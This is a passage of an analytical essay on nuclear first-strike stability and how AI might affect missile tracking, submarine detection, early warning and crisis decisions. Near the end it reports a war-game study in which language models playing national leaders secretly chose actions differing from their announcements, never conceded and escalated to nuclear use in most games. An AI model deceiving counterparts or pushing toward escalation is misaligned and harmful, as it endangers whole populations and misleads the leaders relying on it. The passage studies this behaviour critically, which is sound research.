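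The calculation for B's build-up starts from the number of missiles that must survive. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, used the same starting point when discussing a treaty to limit both sides' missiles. To keep 240 launchers, B needs 240/(1 − d), which rises steeply as d approaches 1. The 4,800 launchers in the last case are probably more than B would need, since A would have to find and hit 4,560 of them to destroy the same share. B could also hide its launchers better or move its warheads to submarines. The column is best read as a measure of the pressure on B, not a forecast of what B would build.

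### B's reasons to fire first

B's chief of staff worried that B would have to fire its missiles or lose them. In the model, B does not face that pressure if it cares only about damage to itself, because it cannot destroy A's nuclear forces, and A can do as much harm to B whether B fires early or waits. B has a reason to fire early only if it wants its missiles to hurt A, or hopes that firing a few of them would make A stop.

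The RAND formula allows for the first of these motives. Suppose A can destroy 95 percent of B whoever strikes first, and λ has its usual value of 0.3 for both sides. The index is then 0.95 when A can destroy 20 percent of B's launchers, 0.42 when it can destroy 80 percent and 0.13 when it can destroy 95 percent. Nearly all of this decline comes from A's side. B's ratio of costs falls only from 0.99 to 0.80, so under these assumptions the tracking system gives its owner a much stronger incentive to strike first than it gives its target.

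Analysts can only guess at L, the value a government places on hurting its opponent, from its history and behaviour, and their guess can change the result. Canavan compared several stages of American and Russian arms reductions with L at 0.6 for both sides. At every stage, the side with the more survivable force had a reason to attack if it was confident enough that it could strike first. When Canavan halved L for both sides, that reason disappeared in almost every case, even with the same forces.

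### What the arithmetic leaves out

The model also treats d as known, but no government could know how well its tracking system would perform in an attack it had never attempted. Suppose A's experts think an attack guided by the system is equally likely to destroy 65 or 95 percent of B's launchers. The average is still 80 percent, but the average damage from retaliation falls from 45 to 40 percent because the first warheads to arrive do the most harm. A leader who went by averages would therefore have a threshold of 42 percent, slightly lower than before. The threshold would be 69 percent for a leader who assumed the attack would destroy only 65 percent of the launchers, and 15 percent for one who assumed it would destroy 95 percent.

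Leaders in a crisis might not treat this uncertainty consistently. Davis expected them to dwell on the worst case when rejecting an option and on the best case when desperate. The same uncertainty affects B's build-up. If B assumes that A can destroy 95 percent of its launchers but the real figure is 80 percent, it will aim for 4,800 launchers when 1,200 would be enough.

The model also takes q as given, but A's belief that B will attack depends partly on what B believes about A, as in Schelling's 1958 paper on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. If B learns that A would strike on a 15 percent suspicion, B has more reason to expect an attack and to put its forces on alert. A may take the alert as evidence that B is about to strike.

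This matters for one of the RAND analysts' less popular conclusions, that the superpowers should put submarines to sea and disperse mobile missiles early in a crisis. The model partly supports this. If B's dispersal cuts the share of its launchers that A can destroy from 80 to 50 percent, A's threshold for striking rises from 48 to 82 percent. But the dispersal might also alarm A. If it raised A's estimate of the chance of an attack from 30 to 60 percent, the estimate would still be below the new threshold, but a rise to 90 percent would give A a reason to strike.

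The model also leaves out limited strikes. A can only wait or attack all of B's launchers, and B then retaliates with everything it has left. Real leaders could fire a single weapon as a warning or attack only military bases. The political scientist Robert Powell assumed that a state would rather give in than start a general nuclear war, so an advantage in striking first need not lead anyone to strike. Canavan replied that attacks confined to military targets might leave a state better off than giving in would, and that the advantage would then matter. Powell's assumption seems reasonable for a war that destroys 45 percent of a country. It is less plausible for an exchange that both sides expect to keep small, though neither could be sure of doing so.

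Other nuclear states complicate the calculation. A might hold back if attacking B would use up weapons it needs against a third country, and that country might start building its own launchers if B acquired thousands. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* (Best and Bracken, 1995) extended the RAND approach to all the major nuclear powers and every coalition they might form. Canavan's three-sided calculation suggested that a strong state would want to destroy a small arsenal before it grew, and that the weaker state might therefore strike first despite the terrible consequences. Canavan acknowledged that no such strikes have happened, and took this as a sign that real governments care less about damaging their rivals than he had assumed.

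Acton agrees that such models were too narrow, and notes that some of the people who built them said so. But he objects to critics who treat these faults as a reason to abandon strategic stability altogether. He compares this to rejecting nuclear deterrence because one dislikes game theory. Leaders may fear a first strike whether or not anyone can calculate its advantage.

Ellsberg described his framework as "a machine for asking useful questions" and did not expect it to settle policy. He observed that officials often dismissed such frameworks as too simple, then made decisions using much cruder assumptions they had never written down.

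## Whether AI can make nuclear retaliation uncertain

In the worked model, B could still do serious damage to A after losing 95 percent of its launchers. An attacker hoping to escape retaliation from a large nuclear power would have to destroy an even larger share of that power's trucks, submarines and silos together, and the attacker's leaders would have to know beforehand that they could.

The argument that AI could make a disarming first strike possible depends on several steps, and some weapons survive if any of them fails. Software must combine data from many sensors to find the hidden weapons, then track them as they move. The attacker's missiles must arrive before the targets have gone elsewhere and hit all of them within minutes, and the attacker must be confident of this before giving the order. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), an essay on ways to keep retaliation assured, warns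 that mobile missiles and submarines may lose the concealment that has protected them so far.

### Finding the weapons

Machine learning is well suited to finding mobile launchers, for reasons that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. The United States probably collects far more satellite images, intercepted signals and aircraft data than its analysts can examine. Engineers can train software on pictures of the launchers China parades through Beijing and on published details of the vehicles' weight and speed. The software could then rule out most of the countryside from the search.

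Radar satellites can see through the clouds and darkness that used to help hide launchers. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large constellation of them could watch the whole world almost continuously. A defender can still hide launchers in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting, and send out decoy trucks. Lalwani notes that decoys give the attacker more vehicles to check and make each sighting less certain. Better software may learn to tell decoys from launchers, but it cannot recognise a launcher that no sensor has detected.

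Submarines are much harder to find because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Searchers mainly have to listen, and modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports a Chinese naval study of how far away American sonar could detect a submarine near the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide exit to the Pacific. A string of microphones towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres, and a much larger array on the seabed would detect it at 5 to 63 kilometres. For a fast submarine, the ranges rise to as much as 49 kilometres for the towed microphones and 90 kilometres for the seabed array, which is one reason missile submarines move slowly.

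These numbers suggest that monitoring a narrow strait is feasible but monitoring an ocean would be very expensive. A sensor with a range of 6 kilometres covers about 113 square kilometres, so covering 10 million square kilometres would take nearly 90,000 sensors. American submarines can use several times that area. Seabed arrays that always reached 63 kilometres would cut the number to about 800, but they are big fixed installations, and American submarines are probably quieter than the Chinese ones in the study. Detection range also varies with background noise, which in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

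AI can help decide whether a short stretch of sound came from a submarine. A wide search involves thousands or millions of these decisions an hour. Making the software more sensitive helps it catch faint submarines but also produces more false alarms, which can swamp its operators. Better software can improve this trade-off but cannot remove it. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, would improve detection. The improvement would be gradual, and Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

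*Transparent Oceans?* (2020), an Australian study led by Roger Bradbury, is much more pessimistic and warns that the task of keeping submarines hidden "may be insuperable". The two assessments differ partly because Bradbury's team was looking ahead to the 2050s, while Stefanick is confident mainly about the next 20 years. But submarines that enter service in the 2030s should still be at sea in the 2050s, so governments buying them now cannot ignore the later date.

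### Keeping track of them

A sighting goes out of date quickly. Defenders can work out when satellites will pass and move their launchers in between. A research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation (2021) describes how the attacker's uncertainty grows with each of these gaps. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar constellation could follow China's DF-31 missiles continuously if China took countermeasures. There is less reason for that doubt now that far more satellites are in orbit. Li also concluded that the missiles might not survive even without continuous tracking, because the American arsenal was so large. An attacker with enough warheads can bombard the area where a launcher might be.

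At sea, the mathematics of searching favours the submarine. Suppose a searcher needs time T to sweep an area once. If the submarine moves at random, the chance of having found it after time t is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

One full sweep finds the submarine only 63 percent of the time, because it may have moved into water the searcher had already covered. Reaching 95 percent takes about three times as long as a single sweep, and reaching 99 percent more than four times as long. The chance never reaches 100 percent, even though this formula ignores false alarms and assumes the submarine is not trying to escape.

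A hunter can avoid having to search for a submarine by following it from port, as the US Navy did with Soviet submarines in the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". This tracking is the best evidence that missile submarines can lose their protection, but it depended on American submarines being much quieter than Soviet ones. Passive sonar gives only the direction of a sound, so the hunter has to manoeuvre to work out the distance, often moving faster than its target, without being heard. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. The United States also has fewer attack submarines, 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

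Pimpale expects AI to make underwater drones better at operating alone, so that they could follow a submarine after satellites had spotted it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that drones could track submarines in real time, because they are small, have limited power and cannot easily send messages through water. A drone would have to keep up with a nuclear-powered submarine for weeks, and could reveal itself by reporting its position. Size is already becoming less of a limit. Horowitz (2026), testifying to a US commission on China, described Chinese plans for underwater drones larger than any other country is attempting. Larger drones can carry more batteries, but their size does not make it easier to send messages through water.

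False alarms also limit tracking. A tracking program joins separate detections into a path, and a few false detections can produce a convincing path for a submarine that does not exist. Stefanick cites research showing that once false alarms become dense enough, a tracking program can fail even with unlimited computing power. The attacker would then need better sensors or fewer decoys.

### The delay before impact

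An attacker with a perfect sighting of a mobile launcher still knows only where it was. Horowitz points out that the attacker has to send the location to a weapon, launch the weapon and wait for it to arrive, while the launcher keeps moving. As a rough calculation, suppose that a launcher can drive one kilometre a minute in any direction, and that a warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres. After t minutes, the launcher could be anywhere within t kilometres of where it was sighted, and covering that area takes at least (t/5)² warheads.

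| Minutes from last sighting to impact | Area the launcher could have reached | Warheads needed per launcher | Warheads needed for 300 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79 km² | 1 | 300 |
| 10 | 314 km² | 4 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 1,257 km² | 16 | 4,800 |
| 30 | 2,827 km² | 36 | 10,800 |

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. On these assumptions, an attack with a half-hour delay would require more than that, and one with a ten-minute delay would use most of the arsenal.

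AI can shorten the time spent on analysis and orders, but not a missile's flight time. It could, however, shrink the area an attacker has to target. Mobile launchers mostly keep to roads, and if software trained on their movement patterns could rule out nine-tenths of the area a launcher could reach in half an hour, an attacker would need four warheads instead of 36. A weapon that could change course in flight as new sightings came in would reduce the number further. An attacker could also fire from closer range. Pimpale notes that a submarine's missile on a low path can cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes.

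In peacetime, the attacker might not need to track launchers. Pimpale observes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China usually keep theirs in known garrisons. A surprise attack would then have to find only the few submarines at sea and hit everything else before leaders could respond. Horowitz's point about delay does not cover this case. The defender could protect itself by keeping some launchers on the move at all times, or by noticing preparations for the attack and dispersing its launchers.

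### Destroying everything, and being sure of it

An attacker that could reliably destroy one launcher would still struggle to destroy hundreds. If A has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of B's 300 launchers, and the outcomes are independent, there is only a 5 percent chance that none survives. To be 95 percent sure of destroying them all, A would need a 99.98 percent chance against each one. In practice the failures would probably be linked, since a single trick that fooled A's software could save dozens of launchers. Submarines leave even less room for error because, as Winter-Levy notes, one may carry as many as 200 warheads.

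The attacker could instead try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten a command system, and also the hardest to assess. Its most realistic use might be to delay retaliation while missiles were on their way. But nuclear command systems have many separate channels, some of which may not be digital, and defenders can use AI to find their own weaknesses. Britain's submarines also carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the government has been destroyed.

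No state could rehearse such an attack, because it cannot practise on all of its rival's submarines, and testing malware on the rival's command network might look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon and, if so, would be sure enough to attack. The defender may also have countermeasures that it has never shown anyone, which the attacker's software could not have learned to recognise. Sethi (2026) argues in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* that this uncertainty keeps the foundation of deterrence intact, because no attacker can rule out retaliation.

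How reassuring that is depends on how much retaliation is needed to deter an attack. Winter-Levy describes two views. Most academic specialists think an attack that destroyed 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, since the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. AI is far more likely to raise the share of weapons an attacker can destroy from 60 to 90 percent than to raise it to 100. If the second view is right about how leaders think, the threat of retaliation could lose some of its deterrent effect long before any country could destroy all of a rival's weapons.

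### What a wide AI lead could change

Some of these obstacles depend little on how good AI is. Seawater will still block radar, missiles will still take minutes to arrive, and nobody will be able to rehearse a disarming strike. Other obstacles exist because satellites, drones and sensors are expensive, or because software is not yet good enough to use them well. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike is physically possible but has been too expensive at the necessary scale. By the mid-2030s, AI could be doing most of the design, testing and administrative work in military industry, cutting costs about tenfold for the leading country but not for its rival.

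The tenfold figure looks optimistic on Pimpale's own evidence, which comes from the accounts of two rocket companies. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent went to building and launching rockets. If AI eliminated all other spending, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, the cost of building and launching would also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths.

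Pimpale gives reasons why the cost might fall a long way. Some of it is for office work, and some components sell for far more than their parts are worth. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Still, metal, fuel and welding have to be paid for, and a threefold saving is much better supported than a tenfold one. Even a threefold saving could matter for a radar constellation. It would matter less for a network of 90,000 underwater sensors, some of them in waters where the other side could destroy them.

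Arguments that nuclear retaliation will remain assured because software improves slowly have become less convincing. Horowitz accepts that tracking would become more dangerous if AI advanced faster than most experts assumed, and illustrates their uncertainty with a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to take about 45 years to do mathematical research. Nine years later, Pimpale reported that AI had made discoveries in mathematics and physics, and that its abilities had grown at roughly the same rate across various fields. Image analysis, sonar processing, drone navigation and cyberattack are all partly software problems, so it would be unwise to assume that any of them will stay difficult.

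Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build and deploy the hardware for a disarming strike, and puts the American lead over China at about seven months. That lead would be too short unless it grew, which Pimpale thinks it might, because stronger AI can speed up its own development. Winter-Levy expects armed forces to adopt even a sudden breakthrough slowly, since they would have to test it and change their plans before risking the country's survival on it.

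The rival's response also depends on whether it notices the improvement. Thousands of new satellites or seabed sensors would be obvious, and would give the rival time to react. Winter-Levy worries more that a state could suddenly get better at analyzing data it already collects, because other states might not find out. Mobile launchers are more exposed to this than submarines, since satellites have probably already photographed many of them. The countries most at risk are therefore likely to be those with small land-based forces and no quiet submarines, such as North Korea. Most of the reassuring studies are about the United States, Russia and China, and their conclusions may not apply to these smaller forces.

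### AI that helps the defender hide

The defender can use the same technology, often more easily. Stefanick argues that new sensors and drones will protect missile submarines faster than they threaten them. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in seas near home, where they can lay and repair sensors under the cover of their own aircraft. An enemy submarine hunting them has to pass these sensors, which are more likely to detect it the longer it searches. If the defender has chance a of detecting the hunter in a given hour, and the hunter has chance b of detecting the missile submarine, the defender succeeds first with probability a/(a + b). A defender with enough sensors to make a three times b would detect the hunter first 75 percent of the time. A missile submarine can also deliberately lead a hunter that is following it across the sensors.

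Decoys are another cheap way to protect nuclear forces. In shallow water, a looped recording of a real submarine may be enough to waste a hunter's time, because the water removes many of the details that would expose the recording as fake. Russia has advertised an underwater drone, Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and travel 1,400 kilometres. Lalwani cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI could make military deception good enough to offset improvements in surveillance. On land, software could time a launcher's movements to avoid satellites and make decoy trucks behave like real ones.

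AI could also strengthen retaliation by protecting communications or keeping weapons out of an attacker's reach for longer. Horowitz suggests that a country with few nuclear weapons might benefit from uncrewed aircraft or vessels that could stay out for months, longer than crewed ones could. Most governments would hesitate to give up that much control, though Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) lists more resilient deterrence among the opportunities that AI and other new technologies offer.

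Some ways of making retaliation more certain also make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy's examples are driving launchers faster, sending them fewer signals and letting lower-ranking officers order a launch. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) expect that states would consider more extreme measures, including automatic launch, if they feared for their arsenals.

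### The stability-instability paradox

Certain retaliation might also encourage smaller wars, as the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965. If both sides know that all-out nuclear war would be suicidal, neither expects the other to start one over a limited attack, so limited attacks look safer. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox.

Goldstein and Salib apply similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A country that developed it first might be unable to disarm its nuclear rivals but still have far better conventional forces. It could fight more proxy wars, confident that nobody would use nuclear weapons over them. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, and point out that American nuclear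 weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine.

The usual reply, associated with Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis, is that nobody can be sure a limited war will stay limited. Winter-Levy describes confrontations between nuclear powers as tests of nerve, in which the side that cares more can take steps that raise the risk of nuclear use. An economy about 15 times the size of Russia's gives Washington little leverage over matters that Moscow considers vital. Horowitz adds that countries already plan for nuclear use if a conventional war goes badly, and that conventional attacks could endanger nuclear command systems if nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. These replies are stronger when a nuclear state's own territory or government is at stake than in the distant proxy wars that Goldstein and Salib have in mind.

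Even if the paradox is real, making retaliation less certain would be a doubtful remedy. A's defence minister hoped that B would be slower to start a war if A could find its missiles, and supporters of damage limitation make a similar argument. But A would also have less to fear from escalation, so it might become more willing to start a limited war itself.

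## How AI changes the temptation to strike first in a crisis

In the worked model, A prefers to strike first once its estimate of the chance that B will attack exceeds its strike threshold. AI can increase the temptation by lowering the threshold or raising the estimate. It can also give leaders less time to check the estimate, or make them trust a bad one. Only some of these effects are crisis instability in Acton's sense, which requires fear that the opponent will strike first.

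| What AI changes | Example | Crisis instability in Acton's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of striking first | Software finds more of the opponent's missiles or disables its command system | Yes, if the attacker fears an attack; no, if it simply sees a chance to win |
| Belief that an attack is coming | A warning program mistakes an exercise for preparation to attack | Yes |
| Time to decide | Radar detects a missile later than it used to | Only if a frightened leader strikes for lack of time to check |
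| Judgement of those deciding | A program gives a leader bad advice | Yes, if it exaggerates the threat of attack; no, if it recommends nuclear use to avoid losing a war |

A launch ordered after a false report of missiles in flight counts separately, as accidental use.

### Earlier warning and the people who read it

The main argument for AI in early warning is that it could give leaders more time. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests that software that recognises a launch sooner could recover some of the minutes lost to faster missiles. Leaders could use that time to deliberate, and would be less likely to strike because of a false warning.

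The value of a few extra minutes depends on how much time leaders have to decide. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) puts the traditional time for checking a warning and choosing a response at 15 to 30 minutes. It argues that hypersonic gliders, which can manoeuvre around sensors, cut this to less than ten. That probably overstates the loss for countries whose satellites can detect the heat of a rocket launch, since they would still know that something had been fired. Still, haste affects decisions. American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days of the Cuban Missile Crisis and dropped them later, but a leader with eight minutes would not have time to reconsider.

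Making warning software accurate is harder than making it fast. No one has data from a real nuclear attack, so engineers have to train the software on simulated ones. They can count its false alarms in peacetime, but they cannot measure how reliably it would detect a real attack. Horowitz adds that an opponent or a third party might hack the software or feed it false signals.

Human operators are supposed to catch such errors. In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system, though his superiors might also have had doubts. Oko did not use machine learning. The worry about AI is that governments might employ fewer watch officers, or that officers might be less willing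 to overrule a program that was nearly always right.

Experiments support the second worry. Horowitz cites research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people using a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events the aid did not point out, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. In 2003, misplaced confidence in the Patriot air defence system's target identification contributed to attacks on friendly aircraft. Shanahan expects time pressure and stress to worsen this automation bias in a crisis, and warns that one program's error could spread through others that use its output.

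Armed forces know about these problems and have strong reasons to avoid them. Horowitz points out that they test their systems, want control over their weapons and can train operators to question a machine. He expects overconfidence to be most dangerous when a technology is new. Later, people may trust it too little and ignore a good program that could have shown that a warning was false. A little too much doubt may still be useful in missile warning, because it protects against automation bias.

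### A Soviet attempt to predict an attack

Other warning systems look for signs that an opponent is preparing to attack. They affect crisis stability more directly than launch detectors do, because their alarms could prompt a state to strike before anyone has fired.

The Soviet Union tried to build such a system in the 1980s. The KGB, its main intelligence service, secretly announced the programme in 1981 under the name RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes it using files from the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Officers abroad had to report on indicators such as blood bank stocks, the movements of senior officials and activity around the White House car park. By 1986 the list had grown to 292 indicators, of which the Stasi said it could cover 226.

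A special KGB unit also ran a computer model called VRYAN. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that has since been partly declassified, the model compared Soviet and American strength and was supposed to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes more of the review, which describes a database of over 40,000 weighted elements and more than 200 KGB employees entering new data.

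VRYAN counted Soviet weakness as a sign of danger because weakness might tempt the United States to attack. But a rival that could gain by attacking may not intend to. In the worked model's terms, VRYAN could count a low American strike threshold as evidence that an American strike was coming.

The reports from abroad were also unreliable. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said officers had to send alarming information even when they doubted it. These reports alarmed Moscow, which asked for more. A program that added them up would have counted reports prompted by Moscow's own demands as evidence of an American threat.

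In November 1983 NATO commanders practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Several RYaN indicators, the signs of attack that Soviet intelligence watched for, would have been visible. The United States had flown 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence as part of the wider manoeuvres, participants put on protective gear, and NATO was using a new format for nuclear release messages. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The NATO officers in charge saw signs of this and did nothing in response, which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later judged to have reduced the danger. They acted on instinct, since no one had told them how worried Soviet leaders might be. Software trained to spot preparations for war might have advised them to raise their own alert level.

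Historians disagree about how close this came to war. American intelligence estimates in 1984 dismissed the Soviet alarm as propaganda, but the Board concluded that it was real, and a CIA (1997) study also found that view closer to the truth. There is less evidence that the computer model made the crisis more dangerous. The KGB set up its 50-officer RYaN division only in July 1984, and the Stasi began collecting in earnest in 1985, so many of the figures cited for the programme date from after the scare. However, in August 1984 a senior KGB official, Lev Shapkin, told the Stasi about "the problem of not getting deceived", which Schaefer and colleagues read as worry that false warnings could lead to a pre-emptive Soviet strike.

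### Why fewer false alarms can lead to more mistaken strikes

Suppose that A has an AI system that looks for signs that B is preparing a nuclear attack. A's belief after an alarm depends on the chance of an attack beforehand (p), the share of real preparations that the system detects (h), and how often it raises an alarm when B is preparing nothing (f):

belief after an alarm = p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

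If p is 1 in 1,000, B would be preparing an attack in 100 out of 100,000 such situations. A system with 99 percent detection would catch 99 of them. If it raised a false alarm in 1 in 100 harmless situations, it would raise 999 false alarms, and only 9 percent of all its alarms would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would leave about 100 false alarms, and 50 percent of alarms would be right.

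In the worked model, A's strike threshold is 48 percent if it can destroy 80 percent of B's launchers. Only 9 percent of the old system's alarms were correct, so a careful leader would never have acted on them. Half of the new system's alarms are correct, which is above the threshold, so the leader would strike every time one sounded and be wrong half the time. The new system produces 90 percent fewer false alarms, but mistaken strikes rise from none to about 100 in 100,000 situations.

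If A can destroy only 20 percent of B's launchers, its threshold for striking first is 96 percent, and a belief of 50 percent is far too low. A can wait and investigate. Better warning with fewer false alarms only helps here, because most of B's forces would survive a strike and A would gain little from it.

The result changes if a careless leader hears that the system detects 99 percent of preparations and wrongly concludes that each alarm is 99 percent certain. This leader would strike on every alarm, so the better system would cut mistaken strikes from 999 to about 100. Better warning can therefore make this leader less dangerous, even though it can make a careful leader more dangerous.

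The calculation started from a quiet period. In a crisis, A would already think an attack more likely:

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Belief after an alarm, 1 in 100 false alarms | Belief after an alarm, 1 in 1,000 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 20 | 84% | 98% |

If the starting chance is 1 in 20, an alarm from the better system raises it above even the 96 percent threshold. But striking would then reduce A's expected damage by only about two percentage points, from 93 to 91 percent of the country.

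The false-alarm rate would probably rise in a crisis too. CISSM notes that both sides may take seemingly routine steps to prepare their forces for a possible war, and these could look like preparations to attack. Suppose false alarms rise to 1 in 10 but A's leaders still believe the peacetime figure of 1 in 1,000. If the chance of an attack was 1 in 20 before the alarm, they would think the alarm was 98 percent likely to be real, when the true figure was 34 percent.

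Combining many indicators, as RYaN did, adds another source of error because the indicators may share a cause. Suppose each indicator is three times as likely to appear if B is preparing an attack than if it is not. Five independent indicators would raise A's belief from 1 in 1,000 to about 20 percent. But if one exercise caused all five, they would provide no more evidence than one indicator, and A's belief should rise only to 0.3 percent. An adversary could also create several indicators at once. Shanahan warns of faked recordings of leaders and disinformation designed to manipulate warning indicators.

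### Human teams with a cyber weapon

AI could also increase the advantage of striking first by helping to disable an opponent's nuclear command system. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game to study how people act when they think they can disable such a system. The game covered cyber operations in general and did not involve AI, but its findings should apply to an AI-built cyber weapon that leaders trusted.

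The 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong, nuclear-armed neighbour. Some teams had a cyber weapon, or "exploit", that was highly likely to cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Some learned that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. Others were in both situations, or in neither. Each team wrote a plan for a first crisis, and most then wrote one for a more serious crisis in which the neighbour had invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

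No team launched a nuclear attack in the first crisis. In the second, 21 percent of teams with only the exploit did so, as did 11 percent of teams with both the exploit and the vulnerability. No team without the exploit used nuclear weapons. If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages represent about six and three teams, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

Many other teams planned to disarm the neighbour without using nuclear weapons. In the second crisis, 43 teams described plans to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of these plans included a cyberattack on its command system. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability contained almost the same warnings about uncertainty, but players tended to trust their own exploit and play down the enemy's. Just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

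Schneider and colleagues say they are measuring crisis stability, but they use the short version of Acton's definition, "the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first", which leaves out fear. The 21 percent figure therefore includes teams that attacked because they saw an opportunity. The more relevant result for Acton's full definition is that no team with only the vulnerability launched. Players in this group often said the vulnerability had made them more cautious. Fear and opportunity overlap, though, since every team in the second crisis had reason to fear an attack, and one team with both the exploit and the vulnerability planned to use the exploit to buy time against an attack.

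These results fit the worked model, in which the tracking system gave A a much stronger reason to strike than it gave B. They are weaker evidence about a country whose missiles are in danger of being destroyed, because some vulnerable teams held back out of doubt that their weapons would launch at all. The commander of an exposed missile truck, by contrast, knows that the missile will work now but may be destroyed within an hour.

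The game also had no live opponent, so no team could frighten another into going on alert and then react to that alert. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be. The teams also argued among themselves, and one player who pushed for nuclear use reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the cabinet.

### Language models as national leaders

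In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put language models in charge of two nuclear-armed rivals. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the model had chosen, without telling the opponent.

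At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear attacks happened three times. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the accident rule caused the other two by making GPT-5.2's choices more extreme.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17 percent of its games without a scenario deadline and in all of its games with one. Tests run only in calm conditions could miss this behavior, though the deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

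Most of these games measured general willingness to escalate, in disputes over minerals, alliances or a regime's survival, where a player might use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Only the "First Strike" scenario directly tested crisis stability in Acton's sense, and its instructions nearly decided the outcome by stating that the opponent might launch within hours and that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". A player who believed this would be far above the strike threshold. Gemini launched its deliberate all-out attack in this scenario. In another First Strike game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and chose to de-escalate.

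The scoring also rewarded aggression. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. The percentages are a poor guide to what current systems would do, because they come from only 21 games and all three models have since been replaced by newer ones.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data about language models but not about how people behave in a crisis. They suggest, plausibly, that the models are aggressive because published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, while officials discuss their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them. Models and people also differed in an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, cited by Payne, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security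 experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

Whether this matters in a real crisis depends on how much leaders would listen to a model. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to follow a machine's advice against it. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, are more worried, because fluent text can make people think that a system has reasoned about a problem and looked for the truth. Leaders would probably resist a program that told them to launch, but they would find it harder to resist a biased summary of what the enemy was doing.

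### Faster wars and launch on warning

Armed forces want AI partly to act faster than their opponents. Horowitz describes how this speed could make a country fear losing a conventional war so quickly that its leaders would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear use. The country might respond by adopting launch on warning, or by allowing lower-ranking commanders to launch nuclear weapons.

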